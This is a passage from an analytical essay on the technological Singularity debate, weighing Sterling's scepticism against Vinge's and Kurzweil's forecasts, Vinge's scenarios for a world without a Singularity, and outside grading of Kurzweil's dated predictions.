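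Neither Vinge's argument nor Kurzweil's depends on infinity. Vinge had rejected the idea in 1998, and Kurzweil (2006) did the same in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, which answered a similar complaint from Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of *Wired* magazine.

The lack of a definition is a bigger problem for claims about *how much* intelligence there will be. Kurzweil's figure for 2045, a billion times all human intelligence, is really a number of operations per second, and nobody knows what it would mean to be a billion times as intelligent.

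Good's runaway has a subtler form of the same problem. In the series of machines where each redesign adds half as many points as the one before, the total gain never exceeds 20 points. But if someone scored the same machines by how many times they had halved the remaining distance to that ceiling, every redesign would add exactly one point and the score would rise forever. Whether the improvements shrink depends on the scale, and without a definition there is no reason to prefer either scale.

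However, judges can test a claim that machines will surpass people just by comparing the two. Vinge's (2010) test is whether a creature beats humans in every intellectual and creative dimension. Judges can apply it one task at a time, and they don't need a theory of intelligence to see which of two proofs is correct. So the argument from definition refutes Kurzweil's claim of a billionfold increase in intelligence, but not Vinge's claim that superhuman minds will exist.

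Sterling was not much more careful with the word "intelligence" himself. In a 2006 conference talk that Boing Boing (2006) excerpted, he said that computers don't "think" and don't have "intelligence". If the word is too vague to support a prediction that machines will be intelligent, his claim that they aren't has the same problem.

Sterling may have meant something simpler. In *Histories of the Future*, a review of Sterling's book *Tomorrow Now*, Shaviro (2003) gives the argument that computers perform specific functions for us, and that it is silly to expect such useful things to replace us. But tractors are useful to farmers, and they replaced horses and most farmhands.

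### Earlier ends of the world

Sterling remarked in June 2004 that the world was still intelligible. That was too soon to test Vinge's forecast, because Vinge had said he would be surprised if the Singularity came before 2005.

The long record of failed predictions about the end of history is a better reason for doubt. But the record contains only failures partly because we stop calling a prediction an "end-of-history notion" when it comes true. If somebody had warned a band of hunters that farming would end their way of life, they would have been right, and we would treat the warning as part of the agricultural revolution instead.

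Sterling also has a very strict standard for what counts as the end of the world. In the online discussion *Bruce Sterling* (Lebkowsky and Sterling, 2003), a reader asked him about the future of doom cults. He replied that even a nuclear holocaust doesn't end the world, because somebody still wakes up the next morning and has to find breakfast. He imagined a historian writing that there used to be nine billion people and now there were about 750 million. By this standard, history continues after 92% of humanity has died. He may be right, but this would do little to reassure Vinge, who feared for the people.

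Sterling picked three precedents, each of which resembled a Singularity in one respect. The atomic bomb was sudden and changed the world, LSD made its users feel that everything had changed, and computer viruses multiply exponentially. In his view, by 2004 LSD had more or less disappeared and the bomb had become one problem among many.

None of Sterling's examples can invent anything, whereas Good's and Vinge's runaway depends entirely on machines that design better machines. People did not absorb the nuclear bomb just by getting used to it; they also needed treaties, inspectors, permanent vigilance and some luck. Computer viruses support Sterling better, because their exponential copying did run into resistance. Vulnerable machines are limited in number, and people wrote software to protect them.

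Terry Bisson, another science-fiction writer, offered a more impressive precedent in an editorial for *Postscripts* magazine. He thought the Singularity had already happened without our noticing. His mother's generation was born into a world of fire, horses and steam, and by the end of their lives no two cities were more than a long day's journey apart. He thought technological change had since begun to slow. The change he describes was enormous and affected almost everyone, yet people absorbed it within one lifetime. This is good evidence that humans can adapt to new technology, though none of that technology was more intelligent than they were.

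Vinge's precedents were the Cambrian explosion and the rise of humans among the animals, and the animals did not absorb the humans. Sterling's examples are relevant if AI remains a tool, and Vinge's are relevant if it becomes a new kind of creature, but we cannot tell from either set of precedents which will happen.

### Looking for symptoms

In the 2013 essay, Sterling wrote that all the symptoms of a coming Singularity were absent. He said that computer hardware was not accelerating beyond control and that "self-aware" machines were no closer than in the 1960s.

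Sterling was right that hardware was not improving at a runaway pace. Clock speeds had stalled by then, though the price of computing was still falling exponentially. Self-awareness was a poor symptom to choose, because it is at least as hard to define as intelligence and there is no agreed way to detect it in a machine. But Vinge had invited that test by writing about computers that are "awake".

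Three years before Sterling's essay, Vinge looked at much the same world and felt he was watching "not a trend, but an avalanche". His evidence was that supercomputers were keeping up with Moravec's forecasts, that computer models and statistical methods had taken over the sciences, and that people with constant access to networks were already thinking differently. All of this was true, but it would also happen in a world that only ever gets a glut of technical riches. Vinge and Sterling disagreed mainly about which facts would count as symptoms of a coming Singularity, and less about the facts themselves.

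The most important development came in the autumn of 2012, a few months before the essay appeared, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton won an image-recognition contest with a neural network. It failed on about 15% of the pictures, compared with 26% for the runner-up. Few people outside the field saw this as the start of anything, and it had nothing to do with self-awareness, but the AI of the 2020s developed from it.

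How much a lack of symptoms counts against the Singularity depends on the version of the theory. In Good's version, the big acceleration starts only when machines take over the design work, so a quiet decade beforehand is no surprise. Kurzweil expects continuous acceleration, but he told Kelly that its early stages can go largely unnoticed. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, doubled from 10,000 nodes to 20,000 in a year, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later it was growing at the same rate, but the doubling from 10 million to 20 million had a far greater effect on the world.

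These replies protect the theory at a price. A believer who expects few symptoms before the last moment cannot also treat every new gadget as one. And the quiet years count a little even against Vinge, because he gave dates. Suppose somebody in 2005 thought there was a 50% chance of a Singularity by 2030, spread evenly over those 25 years. By 2013 eight of the years had passed without one. The chance that it would still arrive on time was then

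(0.5 × 17/25) / (1 − 0.5 × 8/25) ≈ 40%

This is a real drop, but nowhere near enough to justify "it's just not happening".

Vinge had also named symptoms that could be observed outside a laboratory. He expected automation to move into higher and higher levels of work. He also thought that science-fiction writers had perhaps felt the impact first, since even their stories about interplanetary travel now ran into his opaque wall.

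Sterling, one of those writers, saw that the Singularity, which Vinge had described as a wall across the future, was convenient for other novelists. In a passage of the 2004 talk transcribed in *Science Fiction Definition via Bruce Sterling*, he complained that his colleagues used it as a source of "plot coupons". If a Singularity has already happened and left pieces of itself lying around, an author can bend the plot any way he likes.

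Sterling also said in 2004 that computer networks had become far faster but water networks had not, and that the world was running short of water. This is a good objection to anyone who expects faster chips to speed up everything else. Kurzweil's answer is that everything of importance will eventually become information technology, once nanotechnology lets people make almost any product from cheap materials and a design file. Vinge could answer that superhuman engineers would build better waterworks. Neither answer could help a city that was short of water in 2004, and Sterling was entitled to judge by the technology that already existed.

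### Who would pay for it?

In 2004 Sterling compared the Singularity to an idea from the dot-com bubble because it had no business model. In 2013 he added that no major power group wanted to provoke a Singularity. He gave the example of Google, which had just hired Kurzweil. He expected Google, as a commercial company, to put Kurzweil to work on ordinary engineering, not to finance the end of the human era.

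The futurist Dvorsky replied the same month in *Bruce Sterling Thinks Artificial Intelligence Has Jumped the Shark* (2013). He drew the opposite conclusion from the news about Kurzweil. Google had hired Kurzweil to help build a rival to Siri, Apple's voice assistant, and Dvorsky saw better assistants as a step towards much more capable AI. He cited one leading researcher who thought that whoever replaced keyword search with real answers to questions could make about a trillion dollars. He also argued that the Pentagon would not let other countries get ahead in military AI, and that even without military or commercial backing, plenty of scientists would work on the problem because they wanted to know how minds work.

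He also quoted the journalist Kevin Drum, who was baffled by Sterling's argument. Drum thought that if nobody ever achieved true AI, it would be because the technology was out of reach, since there was obviously money in it. He also thought that a Singularity, if it happened, would grow naturally out of AI without needing a business model.

Drum identified the weak premise in Sterling's argument, which is that big changes happen only when somebody powerful wants them. Global warming is a counterexample. No company had a business model for it, but companies profited from selling coal, oil and cars, and the warming was a by-product. Vinge had already made this argument about automation, where every small step pays for itself. To defend his conclusion, Sterling would have to show that nobody wants those steps, which was plainly false in 2013.

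Dvorsky's rebuttal has problems of its own. People will try to win a trillion-dollar prize, but the money doesn't make success possible, any more than it does for a cure for ageing. He also accuses Sterling of a common misconception, that a Singularity will come from self-aware machines modelled on the human brain. Dvorsky says it is really about specialised systems that end up beyond human understanding and control. But Vinge's own paper describes "awake" computers, and Kurzweil's main plan was to copy the brain, so Dvorsky is defending a different idea from theirs. A network of stock-trading programs could be incomprehensible and uncontrollable while being superhuman only at trading, and that would not be a Singularity in Vinge's sense.

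There is a better version of Sterling's argument in what the MetaFilter listener remembered. Nobody has to want a Singularity for it to begin, but powerful people might have to allow it to continue. The argument would then go like this:

1. People in power will notice a Singularity approaching before it is too late.
2. They will not want it, because it would end their power along with everyone else's.
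3. They will be able to stop it.
4. Therefore it will not happen.

This argument is valid, and it fits the politicians in his 1994 speech. But it conflicts with his essay, because it works only if the symptoms are visible in time, and Sterling thought the Singularity too unreal to have any. All three premises are open to doubt. The first would fail in a hard takeoff, which would happen too fast. The second fails if some leaders expect to control the machines. Vinge denied the third when he argued that competition between countries makes a ban useless. Sterling's claims about money and power had their real test in the 2020s, when AI became one of the largest investments in history.

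### The Rapture of the Nerds

Some evangelical Christians believe in the Rapture, when Jesus will carry the faithful up to heaven. SF Encyclopedia quotes a character in Ken MacLeod's novel *The Cassini Division* (1998) who calls the Singularity "the Rapture for nerds". Sterling used a version of the phrase in 2004 to describe believers who simply wait for the Singularity, and in 2013 he wrote of an "AI Rapture".

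He complained that these people had given up on ordinary persuasion. They saw no need to motivate voters, raise money or win over the press, because they expected the curve to make them superhuman anyway. He joked that the idea was catnip for intellectuals, who learned that they would be godlike if they were only more like themselves. Michael Lindvall, a Presbyterian pastor, made nearly the same observation in *The Promise of Rapture for the High-Tech Elite* (2011), a newspaper article about one of Kurzweil's appearances. He compared the Singularity to Gnosticism, a religious movement of the second and third centuries whose followers, as he put it, thought that people save themselves by being smart.

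Sterling's description of believers in general as "passive" was doubtful even then. Brand had written for the Long Now Foundation that even the prospect of a Singularity makes people hurry, and that haste had turned from a vice into a virtue. By 2011 Google's co-founder Larry Page and others had helped set up a Singularity University. Even if Sterling was right and every believer did nothing, the hundreds of thousands of researchers on Vinge's list would still have kept working, so a Singularity would not need the believers' help.

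Other critics attributed the belief to the fear of death. IEEE Spectrum's *Waiting for the Rapture* connects it with a yearning found in all cultures and ages, which believers hope to satisfy by uploading their minds to computers. The AI researcher Eric Horvitz, quoted in Commonweal, thought that "technologists are replacing religion" and that their ideas had some of the same appeal as the Rapture.

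At a conference in 2008, reported in *Ray Kurzweil* (2008), Kurzweil replied that the idea had come from more than thirty years of research into technology trends, not from religion. He admitted that the Singularity would do some things religions had tried to do, such as put off death. He said that when people had no rational means of avoiding death, they had persuaded themselves it was a good thing. In 2011 he told the newspaper by email that his thesis rests on a detailed scientific analysis of the history of technology, whereas religions rest on faith.

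Trend research fairly explains how Kurzweil himself reached the idea, but Good and Vinge reached it earlier without his graphs. Kurzweil has also encouraged the comparison with religion. When asked where God fits in, he answered that evolution moves towards ever greater intelligence, beauty and love, which people ascribe to God without limit, so we can view evolution as a spiritual process.

Vinge treated the question more lightly. In his 2010 notes he wrote that journalists and friends will ask anyone who popularises the Singularity whether it isn't just a religious apocalypse. He praised Kurzweil for answering with a good-natured picture in his book. He added that each version of the Singularity resembles a different religion. Digital Gaia, with processors in every object, is closest to animism, the belief that spirits live in ordinary things. He concluded that there are "religious analogies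 in all directions", because technology had begun to touch the deepest questions about mind.

Vinge's reply is better because it explains the resemblance to religion without denying it. Any theory about superhuman minds and very long lives will sound religious, whether it is true or false. Someone's reasons for wanting to believe a forecast don't make it wrong.

They can make it less trustworthy, though. Kurzweil will be 97 in 2045. The 2011 article reports that he took 150 pills a day to slow his ageing, and that thoughts of death made him profoundly sad. He has a reason to prefer an early date, so it makes sense to check his calculation with extra care. Checking his threshold and growth rates does show that the date is uncertain, but that result doesn't depend on his feelings about death.

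The charge fits Vinge poorly, because he did not promise salvation and thought the Singularity might well end the human race. Sceptics can also find comfort in their own view. Sterling used a pope's words, "Be not afraid," to end his case in 2013.

### If one came anyway

Sterling was more afraid than this suggests. In 2004 he sorted people's reactions to the Singularity into five groups. Most people didn't know or care. The rest were enthusiastic transhumanists, passive believers, the terrified, and a resistance that wanted to give up the most dangerous technologies. The best-known member of the resistance was Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Sterling placed himself close to the resistance and said, "Human cognition becoming industrialized is something I actually worry about."

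That worry does not depend on a Singularity. Companies could turn thinking into a factory process, with people supervising machines or competing with them on price, long before any machine surpassed humans at everything.

Sterling also described what a Singularity would be like if he was wrong. There would be several, on different schedules, and they would keep coming. They would be messy, people would still die, and those who lived through them would not feel "post"-anything. He had made the last point in *Tomorrow Now*, where he wrote that "the posthuman condition is banal" and that posthumans would be as bored and frustrated as people have always been.

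Much of this is close to what the believers expected. Kurzweil thought the Singularity would arrive through many small, seemingly harmless steps, and by 2010 Vinge was imagining a great variety of new minds. The promise that people will still die is the only one of these claims that Sterling gives no reason for. Whether a world seems banal also depends on who is asked, since it can seem ordinary to its new inhabitants and still be a catastrophe for the ones they replaced, just as Manhattan seems ordinary to the people who live there now.

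Sterling sketched three ways to stop a runaway technology. First, scientists could award a "Relinquishment Nobel" for responsible restraint instead of honouring the most dangerous discoveries. Second, commerce could destroy the prestige of science and turn researchers into put-upon employees and secretive officials, though he thought that would still be dangerous. Third, a Singularity technology could destroy a few cities, and the frightened survivors could set up a world government to hunt down suspect technologies and the people who work on them. He allowed that benevolent private organisations might do the job more gently.

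A prize for restraint would influence people who care about prizes, but a single well-funded laboratory that doesn't care could defeat its purpose. Kurzweil rejected relinquishment in general because it would drive the work underground, where responsible scientists could not get the tools needed for defence. Turning AI researchers into commercial employees looks worse, because employees do what makes money, and if Dvorsky was right about the trillion dollars, this would speed up their work.

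World government might work, but only after a disaster that united the survivors and still left them in charge. It would also have to find the right people. Sterling thought that the believers, a loose and gentle crowd, would be easy to round up. The researchers on Vinge's list would be much harder, since many of them did not know they were working on a Singularity.

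## 2007: Vinge's picture of a world without a Singularity

Sterling had told the Long Now audience what a Singularity would be like if he was wrong. In February 2007, Vinge described to the same seminar what the world would be like without one. He reasoned that nobody can plan past a Singularity, so a talk on long-term thinking is useful only if it is about futures without one.

In his notes for the talk, Vinge still calls the Singularity "the most likely non-catastrophic outcome for our near future". The Long Now summary shortens this to the most likely outcome, which is a much stronger claim, because Vinge was comparing the Singularity only with other futures that are not disasters. He thought many catastrophes were plausible, and referred readers to *Our Final Hour* by the astronomer Martin Rees, who gave civilisation no better than an even chance of surviving the century. Vinge gave no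 figure himself, but if catastrophe had a 50% chance, a Singularity 30%, and everything else 20%, his sentence would be true even though a Singularity would probably not happen.

His dates also assume that no catastrophe intervenes, so a nuclear war in 2028 would leave the forecast untested. In his 2008 essay he stood by 2030 "assuming we avoid showstopping catastrophes". In *The Technological Singularity*, Vinge (2010) again called a Singularity the most likely non-catastrophic outcome and kept to his original dates.

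Vinge also did not think that every Singularity would be safe. In September 2005 he called the Singularity "not at all a sure thing" and added that it could itself be catastrophic. When a questioner after the 2007 talk asked how long machines might be clever enough to exterminate humanity but not yet wise enough to preserve it, he answered, "About four hours."

### How the dreams would fail

Vinge's Age of Failed Dreams is a future in which nobody works out how to "do the software". It comes about in five steps:

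1. Programmers attempt larger and larger projects to exploit more powerful hardware, and these fail more and more spectacularly.
2. Some failures go so deep that no amount of money can disguise them, and customers walk away.
3. Since nobody can make good use of better hardware, demand for it falls. Manufacturers slow down, and Moore's law ends even though physics would allow further progress.
4. Research on materials slows too, partly because it depends on new generations of computers.
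5. Strong AI, meaning a machine with general intelligence, never arrives. Neither do inventions that would need its help, such as nanotechnology that can build almost anything.

People would be left with wonderful audio-visual entertainment and huge databases that no software could use properly. In 2040, nerds in old people's homes would wander around asking where the Singularity was.

In his 2003 notes Vinge had summed up the problem in a half-joking "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law": the most that software can achieve rises with the logarithm of the hardware's power. If a computer a thousand times as powerful as some baseline scores 3, one a million times as powerful scores 6, and one a billion times as powerful scores 9. Each thousandfold increase adds the same 3 points, which is a smaller proportional gain each time. So when hardware improves exponentially, software improves at best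 linearly, and at some point buyers may decide that the next improvement isn't worth the money.

Something like Vinge's joke turned out to be true of language models. At the rate that Kaplan and his colleagues measured, halving a model's error takes roughly a millionfold increase in computing. If each halving counts as one point of effectiveness, effectiveness rises with the logarithm of computing. Yet demand for hardware soared, because small reductions in error brought abilities that customers wanted. Logarithmic progress would therefore lead to an Age of Failed Dreams only if buyers also lost interest.

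Failed software projects before 2007 had not made people lose interest in computers, which kept selling while chips kept improving. One of Vinge's examples of failure was American air-traffic control. The Federal Aviation Administration began looking into a new system in 1981 and gave up in 1994, after spending more than $2.6 billion, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Why Software Fails*.

Robert Charette has covered hundreds of such failures for IEEE Spectrum, and returned to them in *Trillions Spent and Big Software Projects Are Still Failing* (2025). According to his figures, quoted by Nielsen (2025) in *How IT Managers Fail Software Projects*, global spending on IT rose from $1.7 trillion in 2005 to $5.6 trillion, after inflation, while the success rate of software projects did not markedly improve. Vinge was right that big projects would keep failing, but customers responded by tripling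 their spending.

Most of the demand for chips came from phones, websites and games rather than giant projects. Games mattered more than expected because they created the market for graphics chips, and Krizhevsky's team trained its 2012 image-recognition network on two gaming cards. Large collections of text and pictures became training data. Vinge had imagined entertainment and unexploited databases as consolations in a world without a Singularity, but both contributed to the AI that followed.

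In 2003 Vinge had said to watch progress on large software projects and in applying biological models to massively parallel machines. The software projects went badly, but the work with biological models went very well, and that was enough to keep people buying hardware.

The process Vinge described could still start with AI. If companies can't earn back what they have spent on computing for AI, they will buy less of it, and chipmakers will have less money and less reason to improve their products. Hardware could still stall well short of its physical limits, though the cause would be disappointing revenue instead of programs that don't run.

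### The versions of 1993 and 2005

In Vinge's 1993 paper, the problem is the supply of better chips, not the demand for them. He imagined that the brain might be far more powerful than most researchers thought, or that one of two well-known critics of AI was right. The physicist Roger Penrose argued that human insight involves something no computer can do, and the philosopher John Searle argued that a program only manipulates symbols and understands nothing. In such a world, Vinge thought, engineers would be unable to automate the increasingly complex work of designing chips, and hardware would begin to level off in the early 2000s.

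Searle's argument gives little support to this. He allowed that a program might behave exactly as if it understood, and a program that designed better chips without understanding them would improve hardware just as well. Penrose is more relevant, because he thought that some human abilities are beyond computation, but chip design has not run into such a limit. Intel's Pentium had about 3 million transistors in 1993, and each half of Nvidia's B200 has more than 30,000 times as many. Engineers can design chips this large only because software does most of the detailed work. Clock speeds did stop rising close to Vinge's date, but they stopped because of heat.

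Vinge thought people would probably see a world without a Singularity as a golden age, though it would also be the end of progress. He compared it to a prediction by Gunther Stent, a molecular biologist at Berkeley, in *The Coming of the Golden Age* (1969). Stent argued that progress destroys its own cause, because insecurity gives people a drive to master the world around them, and parents in a safe and prosperous society no longer pass that drive on. He also expected scientific progress to end. Chemistry and biology would run out of deep problems, physics would become too expensive and its questions unclear, and mathematics might become too difficult for a brain that did not evolve for it. A few energetic people would keep the economy going while everyone else lived in idle contentment.

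Delbrück found much of this persuasive. Dickerson objected that a Stone Age farm adviser who measured progress by newly domesticated species would also have seen progress stop. But farming produced a surplus, the surplus fed craftsmen, and their work led to cities and writing. Dickerson thought Stent couldn't imagine what people would do with their new freedom.

Vinge pointed out that Stent had allowed for one exception to his projections, the development of transhuman intelligence. Both men could therefore be right. Human-led progress may run down unless people build something cleverer than themselves. The example of Dickerson's farmers suggests that progress could instead change direction and continue without superhuman help.

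Stent's book later helped prompt the science journalist John Horgan to write *The End of Science*. A review in Salon (1996) complained that books like Horgan's flatter readers by telling them that their own time is like no other. The same complaint could be made about predictions of a Singularity within thirty years.

By 2005 Vinge had become wary of single forecasts. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, told an audience of computing professionals not to buy any trend extrapolation, "however sophisticated". He wanted them to work out several credible scenarios and watch for the early symptoms of each. He gave them four:

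- **The Machines Stop.** Hardware collapses. So many things depend on such similar semiconductor parts that one cause, such as an electromagnetic pulse, could disable them together. Vinge wanted to encourage hobbyists who build things without semiconductors, because they might save civilisation even if they saved few lives.
- **Legacy Software Forever.** Hardware levels off, because its designers run out of ideas or because programmers can't manage any more complexity. Programming becomes a choice between digging through old code and reinventing the wheel.
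- **The Technological Singularity.** Hardware keeps improving at least long enough for people to create their successors.
- **Ubiquitous Law Enforcement.** Hardware improves for a few more years, and governments use it, with some malignant advances in software, to enforce the law everywhere.

Vinge's advice fits badly with his dates for the Singularity, which he had based largely on a hardware trend and still defended. The second scenario became the Age of Failed Dreams. By September 2005, he had added weak demand for hardware to its symptoms.

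### Three long futures

In the 2007 talk Vinge then asked what would happen over the next 50,000 years if the Singularity did not occur. He drew each possible future as a line on a graph of technological power against population. The line for the past climbs from a few tens of thousands of people with 0.3 kilowatts of power to billions of people with 13-gigawatt power stations. Even the Black Death is barely visible on that scale.

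In "A Return to MADness", environmental stress drives nations back to mutually assured destruction, the policy of deterring a nuclear attack by threatening to annihilate the attacker. One "bad afternoon" ends civilisation, and the survivors dwindle to extinction. Vinge was sceptical of the best-known claims about nuclear winter, but he worried that nuclear planners kept raising the level of damage they considered acceptable, and that very clever people worked hard to make the damage worse.

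"The Golden Age" is the happy version. Population declines peacefully to about 3 billion, everyone has a high standard of living, and education and the internet help ordinary people act more wisely than their leaders. Vinge wanted research on extending life, because people who expect to be alive in 500 years have a reason to care what the world will be like then. He thought that even in this scenario humans would probably become something greater eventually, so it may only postpone superhuman intelligence by tens of thousands of years.

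In "The Wheel of Time", civilisation falls and recovers repeatedly. Its heroes are archaeologists and "software dumpster divers" who retrieve lost tools. Vinge considered this much more plausible than the Golden Age and, according to the Long Now summary, thought it the most probable of the three scenarios. In his notes he doesn't rank it against nuclear extinction, though he calls a return to nuclear confrontation "very plausible".

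The length of time involved supports his preference for the Wheel. If the chance of a disaster that topples civilisation is 1% per century, the chance of getting through 500 centuries without one is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. For the Golden Age to have even odds of lasting that long, the risk would have to be below about one in 700 per century.

Similar arithmetic explains why Vinge called self-sufficient settlements off Earth the best hope for long-term survival. Suppose now that each of two settlements has a 1% chance of dying out in any given century. If they fail independently, the chance of losing both in the same century is one in 10,000. If the survivors always resettle the lost one by the next century, humanity has about a 95% chance of lasting 500 centuries. But a war between the settlements, or a hostile superhuman machine, could destroy both at once.

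Vinge also wanted the settlements because people could learn from them. Nobody knows how dangerous nuclear deterrence is, or how fast a ruined civilisation recovers, because there has been only one history to observe. He compared this to medicine, where researchers can discover the risks of a diet by following a whole town for decades, but not from one person's experience. Thousands of separate civilisations could compare their histories by radio.

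The obstacle was the price of reaching orbit, which Vinge put at $5,000 to $10,000 per kilogram, no lower than in 1980. He wanted people to reject any major human spaceflight programme that did not first aim to cut this price at least tenfold. By the mid-2020s, reusable rockets had brought list prices down to roughly $3,000 to $4,000 per kilogram, well short of the cut he wanted. Vinge admitted that cheap access to space would come very close to being a weapon of mass destruction, but he hoped the risk would be small and temporary.

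### Which signs have appeared?

Vinge's papers and talks contain enough symptoms to compare the two futures with the world of December 2026.

| Sign | Future it suggests | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Large software projects fail spectacularly | Failed Dreams | Yes, but they did so before 2007 too |
| One error in an automatic system does damage on a huge scale | Failed Dreams | Yes: in July 2024 a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million computers |
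| Demand for better hardware falls | Failed Dreams | No, it has risen enormously |
| Processors stall while memory keeps improving | Failed Dreams | No, memory has been the slower of the two |
| Chip design becomes too complex to automate | Failed Dreams | No: software does most of the detailed work, and AI helps, though people still direct it |
| Automation reaches higher and higher levels of work | Singularity | Yes, most clearly in programming |
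| People train software instead of designing it | Singularity | Yes |
| Automation causes lasting mass unemployment | Singularity | No, though some occupations may be shrinking |
| Radical ideas become commonplace within months | Singularity | Hard to measure; the idea of superhuman AI took decades |

A sign is useful only if it is more likely in one future than in the other. Software failures are common in both, so they are very weak evidence for either. Rising demand for hardware is much stronger evidence against the Age of Failed Dreams, which cannot begin until that demand falls. The success of trained networks is also strong evidence against it, because Vinge assumed in his account of failure that engineers would never master biological models.

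This evidence does less to support the case for a Singularity. Automation could spread through many kinds of skilled work without reaching superhuman intelligence, and better chip-design software kept hardware improving for decades without setting off runaway progress. AI that greatly accelerated AI research would be stronger evidence for a Singularity than anything in the table.

### A glut of riches

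In 1993 Vinge, citing Stent's book, used the phrase "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed" to describe a world without superhuman minds. Sterling applied it to the present in 2004, and in his 2013 essay for Edge he treated the glut as what Vinge had predicted for a world without a Singularity.

But a glut can also come before a Singularity. Vinge liked to quote "Edelson's Law", which he credited to Steve Edelson: the number of important insights that nobody is making increases exponentially. He blamed this on progress too fast for merely human minds. If progress slowed, people might have time to catch up, and in his Golden Age they would have thousands of years.

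By 2007, Vinge had partly reversed his view of 1993. He now associated the glut with rapid progress and thought a world without a Singularity might eventually absorb it, though he was not very confident. He suspected that biological databases would still fill up faster than anyone could analyse them, and he added "Yeah, right" to the hope that programmers would finally rewrite a century of bad software.

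So the glut that Sterling saw in 2004 and 2013 fits both men's expectations. It would be more informative to see whether the backlog keeps growing, people work through it after progress slows, or machines work through it.

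## How the dated predictions have turned out

Kurzweil has risked far more dated predictions than Vinge or Sterling. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* contains separate predictions for 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099, and the first two sets are now old enough to grade. Kurzweil gave his 2009 predictions an excellent grade, but outside judges gave them a lower one.

### How Kurzweil marked himself

Kurzweil (2010), in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, counted 147 predictions for 2009. He judged 115 of them entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. The first two groups make up 86% of the total, a figure that others often repeat, as Dan Luu noted in a review of futurists' records.

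Some of Kurzweil's older predictions were very good. In *The Age of Intelligent Machines*, which he wrote in the 1980s, he expected a worldwide communications network to emerge in the 1990s and a computer to beat the world chess champion by 1998. The web arrived on time, and the chess prediction clearly came true when Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997.

Many of the predictions for 2009 are debatable. One was that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry". Kurzweil counted it as true because people carried phones in their shirt pockets and pinned iPods to their blouses, although these devices were not built into the clothing.

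He also predicted that most portable computers would have no keyboard, and defended this by counting music players, cameras and game consoles as computers. He pointed out that the full prediction was about devices that make phone calls, access the web and give directions. But most cameras and music players of 2009 did none of those things.

A third prediction was that three-dimensional chips would be in common use. Kurzweil called this true because makers of image sensors and tiny mechanical sensors were stacking their chips. In the same passage he cited a forecast that chips with one important kind of vertical connection would have 6% of the market by 2015.

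Kurzweil has a better defence of the predictions that came true late. In June 2009 no shop sold a telephone that translated speech, but by December translation apps were among the most popular programs for smartphones, so it would be petty to call that prediction a failure. Kurzweil also argued that his predictions were for decades, not single years, so one that was only a few years from coming true was "essentially correct".

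IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* describes a worse problem, which is that a prediction may already be true when it is made and so give no information about the future. In 2005 Kurzweil told an audience that computers would disappear by 2010. If a smartphone in a pocket counts as a computer that has disappeared, that had already happened, because the Treo and the BlackBerry smartphone both came out in 2002.

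### How other people marked him

Stuart Armstrong, who studied AI forecasts at Oxford, was dissatisfied with the ratings he found online and organised his own. In *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), he split Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 into 172 statements. Of eighteen volunteers, nine judged the statements on a five-point scale from true to false. Each received them in a different random order and judged between 10 and all 172. Volunteers on the website Youtopia judged the statements separately.

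Armstrong printed his instructions to the judges in *Assessing Kurzweil: the gory details* (2013). They were to count a prediction for 2009 as true if it had come true by 2011, but to give ambiguous statements no benefit of the doubt. They had to ask what a reader in 1999 would have understood by such a statement, and whether that reader could have profited from believing it. Trivial predictions received full weight.

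Armstrong repeated the exercise in 2020 for the 2019 predictions, with 34 volunteers who made 3,078 ratings between them.

| Predictions for | Who judged | Number | True or mostly true | Undecided | False or mostly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Kurzweil | 147 | 86% | 12% "partly correct" | 2% |
| 2009 | Nine volunteers | 172 | 42% | 12% | 46% |
| 2009 | Youtopia volunteers | 171 | 30% | 13% | 57% |
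| 2019 | 34 volunteers | 105 | 24% | 10% | 65% |

Different ways of counting explain little of the gap for 2009. Even if all 25 of Armstrong's extra statements were false, Kurzweil's 127 successes would still make up 74% of the 172 statements. Lateness also explains little, because Armstrong allowed two extra years and Kurzweil claimed only 12 near misses.

The remaining disagreements are about the meaning of words like "common" and about the facts. One reader of Armstrong's results suggested that ordinary volunteers might not know what was already on sale, while Kurzweil might think new products had spread further than they had. Both mistakes would widen the gap between their assessments. But Armstrong's rule is the right one for the wording, because forecasts are meant to inform people before the event, and a jeweller who had stocked up on computerised necklaces for 2009 would have lost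 money.

It is harder to say whether 42% is a good score, because nobody had a proper baseline. Armstrong thought that even 30% was much better than chance, because the predictions were quite specific, and called Kurzweil an acceptable forecaster "with very poor self-assessment". But some predictions were easy to get right. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first claim false and the second true, so Kurzweil got credit for one of the two even though intelligent roads were not in use. Many of the predictions also depend on the same trends in computing, so they tend to succeed or fail together.

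The 2019 predictions did much worse, and about half were flatly false. The volunteers who rated them unanimously rejected the claims that telephone calls would routinely include three-dimensional images and that simulated touch would be "widely available and fully convincing". The most successful prediction was that a human underclass would still exist. A more impressive prediction, that people would have almost unbreakable encryption while databases recorded practically their every move, did almost as well.

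Kurzweil also expected most teaching and most meetings to be remote by 2019. That did not happen until 2020, when the COVID-19 pandemic moved them online.

Another reader of Armstrong's results noticed that Kurzweil had overestimated how much hardware and biology would change but had done much better on software. Chipmakers had not replaced silicon with carbon nanotubes, but speech recognition and machine translation had become good enough for everyday use, and neural networks were widely used. The reader doubted that anyone in 1999 could have predicted these software advances just by extrapolating from the translation and speech programs of the time. The growth curves since 2005 show the same split between hardware and software.

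Some readers looked for a simple correction to Kurzweil's dates, such as adding ten years or doubling the time he allowed. These rules would move his date of 2045, published in 2005, to 2055 or 2085. They would also move his date for machines that pass as human in conversation, first published in 1999, from 2029 to 2039 or 2059. But machines that can hold a convincing conversation arrived well before 2029, so no single correction works for all his dates.

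### The wager with Mitchell Kapor

The prediction for 2029 is also the one Kurzweil defined most carefully, because he had bet money on it. In 2002 the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet him that no machine would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. The Long Now Foundation administers the bet, and the winner chooses a charity to receive the money. The stake is $20,000, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014).

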